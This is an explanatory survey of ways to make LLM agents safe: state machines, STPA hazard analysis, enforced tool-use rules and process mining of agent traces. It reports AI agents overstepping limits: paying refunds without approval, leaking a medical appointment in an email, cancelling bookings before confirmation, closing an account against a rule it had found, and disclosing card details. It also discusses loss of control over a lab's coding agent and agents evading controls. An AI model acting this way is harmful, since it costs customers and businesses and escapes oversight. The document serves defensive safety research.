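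| MarkovSim, Lei and colleagues | The agent names the next state, and the harness checks that the move is allowed | Engineering simulations |

StateFlow's database agent looks at the available tables, writes a query and then verifies the result, with a separate state for handling errors. Using GPT-3.5, it solved 63.7% of 1,034 tasks, compared with 50.7% for ReAct, a common method that guides the model with a single long prompt. It cost $3.82 instead of $17.70, mainly because its prompts were shorter. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the ReAct prompt to describe a similar workflow, success rose to 57.7%, so about half of the improvement came from better instructions. With GPT-4, the rewritten prompt didn't help, but the state machine still raised success from 60.2% to 69.3%.

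SHERPA improved results in 12 of 15 combinations of model and task. The average gain was 6.6 points for naming parts of a software design, where experts have an established procedure, but only 3.3 for writing code and 2.6 for answering questions. Small models improved in every case, and larger ones in three of six. Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger models could already manage these tasks, though they had also developed the state machines using small models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about whether current models need this help. The safety argument holds either way, because a guard on refunds is useful even if the model rarely breaks the rule.

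MarkovSim used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to build simulations of problems such as the stress in a loaded shell. It ran six problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the reference answer. At most transitions, the harness discards the conversation and builds a new prompt from saved records. Each new prompt began at about 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and stayed below 55,000, even in a run with 1,144 calls to the model. For the refund agent, a manager's refusal would stay in the records and not depend on a condensed conversation. But Lei and colleagues didn't run the agent without the state machine, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

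The two failed runs are more informative about safety, because the state machine worked as designed in both. In one, two individually correct steps used different units. In the other, a stress value with the wrong sign passed every check, including a review by a second model. A refund agent could likewise go through every state in the right sequence and still refund the wrong order for a customer who had placed two.

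WorldBuilder013 and Li provide the clearest evidence that enforcing a state machine improves success more than describing it to the model does. Their state machines improved success in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 16.2 points over giving the model the written instructions. When they gave the model the same state machine as text, without software to run it, success was 16.8 points lower than with enforcement, so the description alone added almost nothing.

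These four sets of experiments measured whether agents completed tasks or followed instructions. None measured how often a state machine prevented an irreversible mistake.

### Letting a model draft the machine

Someone who understands the task has to write the states and guards, which takes time. In *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models*, Abdulkarim, Boyd and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could write them from a plain description. They used eight problems from a university course, such as a dishwasher and a chess clock, and compared the model's drafts with experts' solutions. The F1 score combines the share of a draft's elements that are correct with the share of the expert's elements that the draft includes, and a perfect score is 1.

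| Part of the state machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| States | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Transitions | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Guards | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Actions | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Both models did worse on the guards, which provide the protection, than on the states. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only about half of the guards in the experts' solutions. A draft like this could look complete but let the agent pay without approval. Under the strict marking, a guard counted as wrong if its transition was wrong. Building the machine in stages helped GPT-4o but made Claude's drafts worse overall.

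Both models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable, so these scores don't represent today's limit. Newer systems also check the drafts automatically. WorldBuilder013 and Li had Claude Fable 5.1 support each rule with a quotation from the instructions, and their software discarded any rule whose quotation didn't appear there. This catches rules the model invented but can't detect rules it left out.

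In He and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini drafted plans that a program then checked against the company's rules. About half passed on the first attempt. When the model could reuse procedures that had already passed, 65 of 68 plans passed within the permitted retries, compared with 38 of 60 when it couldn't. These checks are reliable only if the rules are correct and complete. A model drafted the rules, and although the researchers spent a few hours reviewing them for each set of tasks, they still found wrong and missing rules when they audited the results.

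### When the task surprises the agent

The main objection to a state machine is that its designers fix its states and transitions before the run begins. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, argue that a state machine can't change when the agent discovers something the machine has no state for. Suppose the customer adds that the damaged parcel contained a leaking battery. The refund machine has no state for a safety problem, so the agent might refund the money, send the email and close the case without warning anyone.

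The simplest response is to add a fallback state. WorldBuilder013 and Li's machines move to one when an operation fails, and the shop could add one that passes unusual cases to staff. This is safe, but it saves little work if unusual cases are common, and it depends on the agent recognising that the battery is unusual.

Another option is to draft a new state machine for each task. In the system built by He and colleagues, the model writes a plan with its own states, guards and tool calls, and a program checks the plan before the agent calls any tool. In their example, a plan cancels an airline booking if the customer made it within the past 24 hours. The checker rejects this plan because the plan doesn't look up whether the customer has already flown.

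The researchers tested this on 207 tasks with four models and recorded no rule violations. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% of the retail tasks with the system and 53.5% without it. Results were mixed on long tasks involving files and documents. Opus completed 18.6% of these with the system and 30.2% without it, but it broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed without the system. Planning also adds cost because the system writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation. For GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, the cost per task rose from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents.

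Checking the plan alone wasn't enough. In a separate comparison on the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke the rules 13 times with an unchecked plan and still broke them 10 times with a checked one, because the agent doesn't have to follow its plan. Violations fell to zero only when software also checked every call against the rules. This weakens the objection, since the shop can let the agent choose its own steps and fix only the conditions for dangerous calls. The agent could then respond to the leaking battery in a way nobody planned, but still couldn't issue a refund without approval.

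Alderete and colleagues go further and let the graph grow during a run. Their agent places objects on a simulated device to find out which ones switch it on. At first, two particular objects together switch it on. After a few successes, the rule changes without warning, and the device needs three different objects. The starting graph has four states, for testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating the evidence and verifying the answer. A smaller model monitors the run and scores from 0 to 10 how strongly the evidence suggests that the rule has changed. If the score is 6 or higher, the software adds a state for investigating the change and notifies the agent.

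In the hardest version, with 50 runs for each agent, the one with the growing graph was right 90% of the time, the one with the fixed graph 68%, and the one with no graph 70%. Most of the difference between the two graphs came from runs in which the agent answered just after the rule changed, before it had seen any sign of the change. This happened in 14 runs with the fixed graph and three with the growing one. Among runs that continued long enough for the agent to see the new rule at work, accuracy was almost the same with the two graphs, at 94% and 95%. The notification seems to have helped mainly by stopping agents from answering too soon.

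The researchers had also written all the additions in advance, so the graph could grow only in ways they had anticipated. It gave no reliable benefit in two other tests, one where the device worked only 70% of the time and one where the order of the objects mattered.

None of these experiments involved a dangerous action, so they don't show whether a growing graph is safe. A new transition could create a route around an existing guard. When WorldBuilder013 and Li's software extends a machine using recorded runs, it rejects any new transition that bypasses a required step. A shop that let its refund graph grow would need a similar check after every addition, before the agent made its next call.

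## Asking who controls what, and with what information

A guard on issue_refund can work as designed and still let a second refund through if the shop's order record is wrong. Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, has argued since the early 2000s that many serious accidents happen this way, with every part working as intended and the harm coming from how the parts interact. She and her colleague John Thomas therefore map who controls what, and with what information, instead of the order of the steps.

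### Accidents in which no part fails

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also set off the sensors, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The legs, sensors and software all behaved as their designers expected, but the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

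A less serious case happened on Washington State's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars on a moving ferry have their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars, which blocked the ferries until tow trucks came. An analyst using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) could miss this problem, because FMEA asks how the device could fail and the device worked as designed.

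Methods like FMEA examine parts separately and then combine the results. Leveson and Thomas point out that this is sound only if each part behaves the same way alone as it does in the system and there are no feedback loops. An AI agent doesn't meet the second condition, because it has a feedback loop in which every tool result influences its next call.

Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a problem of control. A controller is a person or program that makes decisions to keep a process within limits. It sends commands (control actions) and receives information about their results (feedback). It bases its decisions on its own picture of the process (the process model), which may be wrong. For example, a thermostat beside a sunny window can turn off the heating in a cold house, even though both the thermostat and the heating work properly.

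Their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four stages. The refund agent's most dangerous routine call, issue_refund, can go through all of them.

### Stage 1: losses and hazards

Analysts first list the losses, which are outcomes that someone with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. For refunds, the shop could lose money or a customer could. The analysts then list the hazards that can lead to those losses:

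- **H-1:** The shop has refunded more than it owes on an order.
- **H-2:** The shop owes a refund and hasn't paid it.

A hazard must describe the state of the whole system and leave out the cause. "The payment company's reply timed out" would be a poor hazard because it is only one possible cause of H-1 and would draw attention away from the others. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

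Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the shop must never refund more than it owes". A second constraint covers what must happen if the first is violated. For example, staff must find out in time to stop the payment. Starting from losses also brings in H-2, which is easy to forget when people are worried about an agent doing too much. The FMEA table for the same agent had no row for a refund that never goes out.

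### Stage 2: the control structure

The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram with each controller above whatever it controls. Arrows pointing down are control actions and arrows pointing up are feedback. The part of the diagram that concerns refunds can also go in a table:

| Controller | Control action | What it controls | Where its information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Approve or refuse a refund | The agent | The agent's request, based on the order record |
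| Agent | Call issue_refund | The payment company | The order record, the manager's answer and the payment company's reply |
| Guard | Allow or block the call | The agent's call | The order record and the approval record |

An arrow means only that a controller can send a command, so the diagram shows the manager's refusal whether or not the agent obeys it.

The last column shows a weakness. The manager, the agent and the guard all depend on the order record to know whether the shop has already paid, so they are not three separate checks. None of them gets a list of past refunds from the payment company.

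### Stage 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular situation. Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which this can happen:

| How the action is unsafe | Example for issue_refund | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when needed | The agent doesn't call issue_refund after the manager approves a valid refund | H-2 |
| The controller gives it when it is harmful | The agent calls issue_refund when the customer has already had a full refund | H-1 |
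| The controller gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent calls issue_refund before the manager has decided whether the shop owes anything | H-1 |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Doesn't apply, because a refund is a single act | None |

Duration matters only for actions that continue over time, such as braking a car. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) gives a software example. When a new version of a Google service causes errors, engineers return to the old version in stages, starting with 1% of the service and then 10%. If they stop too soon, the rest of the service keeps running the faulty version.

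Each entry must describe the real situation, not what the controller believes. "The agent calls issue_refund when it wrongly thinks the order is unpaid" mixes the unsafe action with one of its causes, and analysts identify causes in the next stage. They also have to list actions that an existing safeguard should block, because in STPA they analyze the worst case, in which the safeguard doesn't work.

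Leveson and Thomas say the four categories are provably complete, but that claim covers only the categories. An analyst can fill in all four rows and still miss the situation that makes a call dangerous.

### Stage 4: loss scenarios

The last stage is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts the explanations into four classes. Here they are for a customer who receives the same refund twice:

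1. **The controller has the right information but makes the wrong decision.** The order record shows the first refund, but the customer insists that it never arrived and the agent pays again.
2. **The controller has the wrong information.** The order record doesn't show the first refund.
3. **The command changes on its way.** The agent calls issue_refund once, but the shop's software sends the request twice.
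4. **The process responds wrongly.** The payment company receives one request and pays twice.

The second class leads to a scenario that the state machine would not show. Suppose the customer emails the shop on Monday about the damaged parcel and then phones. A member of staff refunds the $300 through the payment company's website. The company sends an automatic notice to update the order record, but the shop's server is restarting and never receives it.

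On Tuesday, the agent gets to the customer's email. It calls read_order, sees no refund and asks for approval. The manager sees the same record and approves. The guard finds an approval and no earlier refund, so it allows issue_refund, and the customer receives another $300.

To prevent this, the shop needs better feedback. Its guard could query the payment company for all refunds on the order just before each payment, and block the call if no answer comes. The shop could also compare its records with the company's every night, which would reveal other lost notices. Marking a refund as "requested, result unknown" wouldn't prevent the error, because the shop's own software never requested the first refund. A better model wouldn't help either, since paying was the right decision according to the order record.

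### STPA at Google

Google engineers describe a similar problem in the company's data centres in an article for USENIX, a computing association. A Google program monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses and reduces the allowance of any service that consistently uses less than it has. In 2021, the program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, so it calculated an allowance well below what the service needed.

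The program held the change for several weeks so that someone could step in, but no one received notice that a change was waiting. The change caused a major outage when it took effect. Google's engineers had worked hard on the rule for adjusting allowances, but they understood less well how the usage figure reached that rule.

In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus writes that most developers design commands thoughtfully but spend much less time, if any, on feedback. He compares a data-flow diagram of 33 boxes, which doesn't distinguish commands from feedback, with a control structure of four boxes from a real Google analysis. In the control structure, the team could see immediately that one of the four controllers lacked information it needed for its decisions.

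Google says its analyses have found hundreds of scenarios, and that each analysis took a matter of engineer-weeks. Thomas and colleagues report that in one case, engineers spent 26 hours and found seven critical flaws in a design that Google had approved and was ready to launch. They say this prevented an outage for every user in a region, and that finding the flaws later would have taken weeks or months. These reports come from people who teach or promote the method, and nobody can verify that the outage would have happened. The flaws are stronger evidence, because the normal design review had missed them.

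Learning the method is harder than those 26 hours suggest. Holthaus says beginners need guidance from someone experienced, and that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure. About half of those who registered for Google's three-day workshop on the whole method attended. Most enjoyed it but didn't go on to analyse their own systems. Google is now adapting STPA to make it more practical for commercial software, as two of its engineers explain in *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*.

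### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. The most striking example, from Leveson's chapter in *An STPA Primer* (2013), is a medical device called a blood gas analyser. A team spent a year on an FMEA of the device and found 75 hazardous scenarios, but missed the one that later led to a recall. One person then spent two weeks on an STPA and found 175, including nine that led to the behaviour behind the recall.

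The two totals aren't directly comparable, because one analyst may count as five scenarios what another counts as one. The STPA also came after the recall, so the analyst may have known what to look for. A comparison at the Electric Power Research Institute avoided this second problem. Experts in several methods, including FMEA and fault trees (which work back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it), analysed the same nuclear plant design. They didn't know that a plant of this design had already had an accident, and only the experts using STPA found a scenario for it. This is better evidence, though it comes from a single accident.

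In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly assigned 21 engineering and computing students to three groups of seven. The students used STPA, FMEA and fault trees to analyse a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. STPA produced more distinct software safety requirements but took these beginners longer. They found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. The experiment counted requirements without weighing their importance, so it can't show whether the extra ones would have prevented serious accidents.

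In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA to a car's collision-avoidance system and got results similar to those of an earlier STPA of the same system. Sulaman had also led the earlier analysis, so the two may not have been fully independent, but the similarity still contradicts the claim that STPA always finds many more scenarios. The students' slower work contradicts the claim that STPA always takes less time.

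These studies suggest that STPA is better at finding harmful interactions, especially in software, and that its speed depends on who uses it. That matters less for the refund agent, because its six tools and the four types of unsafe action give only 24 combinations to consider. The main skill is thinking of the situations and causes.

Language models could do some of that work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) argues that software developers rarely use STPA or FMEA, and that STPA takes too much labour and relies too heavily on experts. The paper proposes having a model carry out parts of a modified STPA while people check the critical steps. It illustrates the idea with an example but doesn't measure how many hazards the model would miss.

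### The calendar agent and the medical appointment

Two of these researchers also worked on *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which starts from an STPA-style analysis and turns the results into rules that software can enforce. The paper's example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar with three tools: list_events reads the calendar, update_event changes an event, and send_email writes to people.

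The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day. It clashes with a work meeting with Bob, so the agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals the medical appointment. There is no attacker, and all three tools work correctly.

A second model could check outgoing emails for sensitive details. But someone would have to foresee the problem, and the checking model might fail to identify a sensitive appointment from its title. It might also block harmless emails. Doshi and colleagues want a rule that makes the leak impossible.

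They begin with the people the agent affects and what those people value, and then turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The people invited to the meeting value timely news, so another loss is a late notice. Doshi and colleagues describe this as an adaptation of STPA, but it leaves out the control structure and the four types of unsafe action. It produces two requirements:

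1. Notification emails must contain only essential details of the event, and no private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it.
2. Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly tell everyone else who is attending.

Software can't enforce these rules as written, because it has no way to determine what counts as a "personal reason" or as "prompt". So Doshi and colleagues translate each rule into a more exact one.

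The first becomes a data-flow rule. Only people attending an event may see its details, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. Each send_email call must leave out whatever the recipient may not see. Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so nothing about it may reach him. This is information-flow control, an established security technique in which software labels data and stops it from going where its label doesn't allow.

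The second becomes an ordering rule. After every update_event, the agent must immediately send one email to each attendee. The agent needs both rules, because it could satisfy the first by never emailing anyone, and the second by emailing everyone the full story.

The refund agent also needs an ordering rule that requires approval before payment and a data-flow rule that prevents a customer's message from counting as approval.

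### Four levels of enforcement

Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four tiers, according to what the software should do:

| Tier | What the software does | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the action | Private data may not go into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | Each attendee must get one email after a change |
| Allowlist | Permits the action without asking | The first email to each attendee after a change needs no confirmation that it is necessary |
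| Confirmation | Asks the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

The aim is to ask the user only when a decision could cause a real loss, since people who see too many requests stop paying attention to them.

Choosing how strict to be is difficult. Doshi and colleagues suggest a cautious policy of blocking send_email whenever the agent has called list_events. That would keep the appointment secret, but the agent has to read the calendar to find a clash, so the policy would also block the emails that the ordering rule requires. Their more practical suggestion is to remove unrelated events from the model's prompt before it writes the email, so that it can't reveal the appointment.

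### Labels for tools and data

To enforce the data-flow rule, the software has to know which data is private. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) offers only optional hints about tools. Doshi and colleagues propose that every MCP server provide at least three labels:

- **Capabilities:** whether the tool can read, write or run programs
- **Confidentiality:** whether the data is sensitive
- **Trust level:** whether the tool's output is verified or untrusted

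The software could then block data labeled "private" from any tool that writes to outside parties. For data labeled "unsure", it could ask the user.

A company can probably trust the labels on tools it built itself. On an open market, the labels would be no more reliable than MCP's existing hints, so Doshi and colleagues suggest using trusted vendors or requiring certification. By default, their data-flow rule treats every event as private from anyone who isn't attending, so nobody has to recognise that a particular event's title is medical.

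### Checking the rules in Alloy

Doshi and colleagues checked the design in Alloy, a language for describing a system precisely and searching for ways to break its rules. Their model represents the steps of a run, the tools and the labelled messages that pass between them. Its private_leak condition is true when private data reaches a tool that shouldn't receive it. Alloy then searches every possible trace up to a fixed size for one that meets this condition.

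Without the rules, Alloy quickly found traces that leaked private data into an email. With the rules and the required confirmation steps, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants. It is important that the agent could still do these tasks, because a system that blocked every email would also prevent such leaks.

The search covers only traces within the size limit, so it could miss a leak that needs a longer run. The result also depends on the labels being right and the software intercepting every call. No language model was involved, so the result applies to the design of the rules and not to the behaviour of a working agent.

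Doshi and colleagues plan to build the software that would intercept the calls and test the process on real tools, but they haven't done either yet. They also plan to measure how many dangerous interactions the process finds, how often it would interrupt users and how much useful work it would prevent.

### A coding agent inside an AI laboratory

The calendar agent has one user and three tools. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of thinking to a whole organisation, a generic AI company whose coding agent works on the company's own software. They ask how the company could lose the ability to limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They pieced the company together from public documents and use three methods to study it, each of which reveals a different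 kind of problem.

System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for finding missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback in a written description of how a system should work. Researchers applied it to material such as AI companies' published safety frameworks. The frameworks describe access controls and monitoring in some detail, but say much less about who keeps the rules up to date. They name someone who can expand the use of a model, but nobody with the matching power to reduce it. These are gaps in the public record, and the companies may have people in these roles whom they don't mention.

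The researchers then used STPA to examine how a safety team, a software engineer and the agent control the company's code. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts down the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. Even if the team makes the right decision, a slow warning or a long company procedure can delay the shutdown, and a list of broken parts would not include either cause.

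Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how ordinary variation in several activities can combine to produce a dangerous result, even when every control works as designed. For example, a reviewer may read the agent's explanation of a change before reading the code, and then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. The shop's manager could do the same with the agent's summary of a complaint. Controls can also weaken together over months, as staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never seem useful and review more changes in the same time.

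Carlucci and colleagues present these as possibilities to investigate. They had no data from inside a company, so they couldn't rank the problems by risk or confirm that any of them occur. Some of the scenarios came from language models, and other analysts might have drawn the system differently. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it isn't suited to an agent that deliberately evades its controls.

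The lack of inside data affects FRAM most, because FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it, and public documents describe work as a company intends it. We would need records of real reviews to find out whether reviewers rely on the agent's explanations.

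## Recovering the map from recorded runs

Flowcharts, state machines and control structures all start from what people expect an agent to do. Once the refund agent has worked for a month, the shop also has thousands of traces of what it did. It may have read some orders twice or emailed customers before paying them, steps that no designer would have drawn. David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Feature Analysis* that when a prompt leaves something open, the same request can lead to different paths and results. They compare recorded runs to find what the prompt should have included.

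Reading the traces one at a time is a poor way to build the map, because few of them match. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, found 1,730 different paths in 2,000 runs by a coding agent. The runs had much more in common at the level of single moves, such as going from editing a file to running the tests, so a map built from those moves can be small even when few whole runs match.

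### Event logs and directly-follows graphs

Process mining is a set of techniques for building such maps, and analysts already use it on business and hospital records. It starts from an event log. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) defines each event in the log as having a case identifier, an activity and a time. For the refund agent, a case is one run and an activity is a label such as "refund".

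The choice of labels limits what the map can show, just as the choice of facts does in a state machine. If the label is only the tool's name, refunds of $300 and $3,000 appear as the same activity.

The simplest map is a directly-follows graph. It has a node for each activity and an arrow from one activity to another if the second ever immediately followed the first. Each arrow is labeled with how often this happened. *Visual Drift Detection for Sequence Data Analysis of Business Processes* (2020) describes the graph as the first output of process-mining tools, and gives the example of a hospital log in which emergency triage leads to a separate check for sepsis.

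Analysts judge a map by two measures. Replay fitness is the share of a run's steps that the map can follow. If a run has T steps and the map permits k of them, then:

fitness = k / T

Precision measures how well the map excludes behaviour that isn't in the recorded runs. A map needs both precision and fitness, because one that lets any activity follow any other has perfect fitness but is useless. Cho and colleagues found that a standard method, the Inductive Miner, produced maps close to this from agent traces, with almost perfect fitness but an average precision of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

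### From traces to a state machine

Cho and colleagues build their own maps in three steps:

1. **Build a prefix tree.** Every run starts at the same root. Two runs share a branch until they take different steps, and then the branch splits.
2. **Merge by last activity.** All the points in the tree where the agent has just done the same thing become one state. If the agent searches, edits and searches again, both searches become the same state and the path becomes a loop.
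3. **Drop rare transitions.** The program removes any transition that occurs only once in the whole log, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The result is a directly-follows graph without its rarest arrows. It can replay a run that is not in the log if every pair of neighbouring steps in that run occurs somewhere in the log and the third step did not remove it. Building the graph takes a fraction of a second, so a shop could rebuild its map after every change to the agent.

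### Three runs of the refund agent

Suppose the log contains three runs, where "approve" means that the manager agreed:

- read, approve, refund, email
- read, refund, email
- read, approve, read, approve, refund, email

In the second run, the agent paid $300 without approval. In the third, the customer reported another damaged item after the manager had approved the refund, so the agent read the order again and asked for a new approval.

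The prefix tree has 11 points, including the root. Merging reduces them to five states, one for the start and one for each activity, with these transitions:

| Transition | Times seen | Result of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| start → read | 3 | Kept |
| read → approve | 3 | Kept |
| approve → refund | 2 | Kept |
| refund → email | 3 | Kept |
| read → refund | 1 | Dropped |
| approve → read | 1 | Dropped |

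The finished map is a straight line from read to approve to refund to email. Anyone looking at it would conclude that the agent always gets approval, although it skipped approval in one of the three runs.

Process miners filter because a single odd trace can make the map too permissive. In an example from *Discovering Relaxed Sound Workflow Nets using Integer Linear Programming* (2017), one such trace results in a map that allows two activities to repeat any number of times. But some filters are much stricter than the one above. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) sets its threshold at about 2% of the number of events, so in a log of 10,000 events, the agent would have to pay without approval about 200 times before the arrow appeared.

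The filter can help if the shop uses the map to flag unusual runs. A new run of read, refund, email has a fitness of only 1/3, because the map has no arrow from read to refund and the replay fails after the first step. That low score could alert someone. But if the log had contained two unapproved refunds, the map would include the arrow and the run would not be flagged. The filter measures how common a transition is, which is a poor guide to whether the shop permits it. A shop that wants to use the map to find hazards should exempt every transition into issue_refund and delete_account from the filter, however rare it is.

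Merging causes a separate problem, even without the filter. The "read" state now has arrows to both "approve" and "refund", so the map permits a run that never happened: read, approve, read, refund. In that run, the manager approves a refund for one damaged item and the agent then pays for two. The map also doesn't record whether any approval came before the latest read. The same arrow from "read" to "refund" covers a payment that nobody approved and a payment that the manager approved before the agent checked the order again, so nobody can tell from the arrow alone whether the payment is safe. The shop could split the state into "read, no approval yet" and "read, already approved", though this would make the map larger.

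Shared labels can make this worse. In the retail logs that Cho and colleagues used, replies from different tools have the same label, so a clean refund would be logged as read, reply, approve, reply, refund, reply, email. Merging turns all the replies into one state, with arrows to everything that ever followed a reply. The map would then permit read, reply, refund, without the approval, even if every recorded run had been clean. Their retail map has 18 activities, and its busiest state has 16 arrows leaving it.

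### What the recovered machines can predict

Cho and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets, covering tasks such as coding, web browsing and customer service. The machines had only 7 to 43 states, but that number reflects how many activity labels the researchers chose, because the method always produces one state per activity plus a start state. They built each machine from 80% of the runs and replayed the rest on it. Fitness was at least 0.997 on every dataset.

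The machines also rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled runs on the seven datasets with reported figures. Shuffling is an easy test, since it usually puts replies before the calls that caused them. Deleting one step from a real run is closer to what happens when an agent skips an approval. The three customer-service machines accepted 20% to 39% of runs with one step deleted.

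Fitness predicted whether a run would fail no better than guessing. Its AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, was about 0.50. Failed runs mostly took familiar steps, but in different proportions from successful runs. Failed coding runs, for example, looped back about twice as often as successful ones, but in web browsing the successful runs looped back more.

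The researchers therefore gave the predictor more detail, such as how often the run visited each state, how many errors occurred there and how surprising each transition was. This raised AUROC to between 0.77 and 0.94 on the eight datasets of real runs with usable labels. It was 0.89 on the only dataset that labels runs as safe or unsafe. The other datasets record whether the agent completed its task, so the predictor's scores on them are weak evidence of how well it predicts harm. The map also accounted for only part of the success. In one comparison on coding runs, a predictor scored 0.79 with only the sequence of activities and 0.81 with the machine's states.

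A simpler monitor checked for loops while the coding agent was still working. On average, it raised an alert about a third of the way through a run. Of the runs it flagged, 86% failed, compared with 84% of all runs, so flagging every run would have been right almost as often.

Cho and colleagues used runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic had attempted the same tasks. For each company, one machine built from all four models' runs replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000, partly because it had been built using other runs by that model. When they built a machine from one model's runs and replayed the other models' runs, average fitness was still between 0.962 and 0.990.

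This suggests that the tools and instructions shape the map more than the model does. A team that replaces its model could keep its old map as a first draft. It would still need new runs, because in the 1% to 4% of steps that don't fit the old map, the new model does something the old one never did. The four models date from 2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

### How many runs are enough

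A map built from traces can leave out a transition just because the agent hasn't used it yet. Cho and colleagues give a formula for how many runs make this unlikely. Suppose there are r transitions, and each appears in a given run with a probability of at least p. The chance that N independent runs all miss a particular transition is at most (1 − p)^N, which is no more than e^(−Np). The chance of missing at least one of the r transitions is therefore no more than r × e^(−Np). To keep this below some acceptable level δ, the shop needs:

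N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

The coding agent's state machine has 51 transitions. If each appears in at least 1% of runs and we accept a 5% chance of missing any of them, we need 100 × ln(51/0.05), or about 693 runs, which are easy to collect.

Dangerous transitions may be much rarer. If the agent pays without approval in one run out of 10,000, p is 0.0001 and N rises to about 69,000. A shop with 200 refund requests a day would need almost a year to collect that many runs, and it would probably change its model or tools before then. A sample of 693 runs has only about a 7% chance of including an unapproved payment.

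The formula also underestimates the runs needed, because it requires each transition to appear only once, while the filter removes transitions that appear only once. Requiring two sightings raises the 693 runs to about 920, if no run uses the same transition twice. Real runs also aren't fully independent, which the researchers found increases the number by about 11% on average. Nobody knows p for a transition that hasn't happened yet, so the shop has to assume a value. The formula can rule out unseen transitions at least as likely as that value, but not rarer ones.

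### Using the map to test the agent

A tester can try to cause a rare mistake instead of waiting for it to happen. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, a program that does this using only the agent's chat window. It looks for workflow boundaries, the points where the agent should check something before continuing, such as a customer's identity or whether the customer really wants to cancel.

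AgentEval first holds 12 to 16 conversations with the agent. In one, it asks what the agent can do. In two, it has the agent complete an ordinary task, and in another it repeats an earlier request to see whether the agent behaves consistently. In the rest, a language model chooses something earlier conversations haven't covered.

Next, a language model reads all the conversations, writes a shared list of activity labels and gives one to each reply from the agent. "What is your reservation code?" and "Please provide the confirmation number" get the same label because they serve the same purpose. The program then draws a directly-follows graph of the agent's activities, keeping rare transitions, and records on each arrow what the customer did in between. For an airline agent, the graph had 46 activities and 54 transitions.

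AgentEval has a model write tests for each activity. Each test follows a recorded route to the activity and then changes one thing. Suppose the airline agent normally checks a booking, asks the customer to confirm and then cancels it. In one test, the customer might confirm before the agent has asked. In another, the customer might insist on cancelling a booking that the agent has just said it can't cancel. For the refund agent, a test could follow the route to the approval step and then include a claim that a manager has already agreed. A separate model reads each conversation and decides whether the agent passed.

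Lin and colleagues tried this on simulated agents for an airline, a shop, a phone company and a bank, with up to 50 boundary tests for each agent and five repetitions. By checking the runs manually, they confirmed that 43 of them had exposed a real fault. Several involved actions that are hard or impossible to undo:

- **Airline:** The agent cancelled an $8,872 booking as soon as the customer asked, without requesting confirmation. The customer withdrew the request in the next message, after the agent had already cancelled.
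- **Shop:** The agent cancelled a $360.55 order before asking for confirmation, then told the customer that no one could undo it.
- **Bank:** The agent closed a credit-card account while a replacement card was in the post. It had already found the rule against doing this.
- **Bank:** A customer gave the wrong card details, and the agent read out the correct ones.

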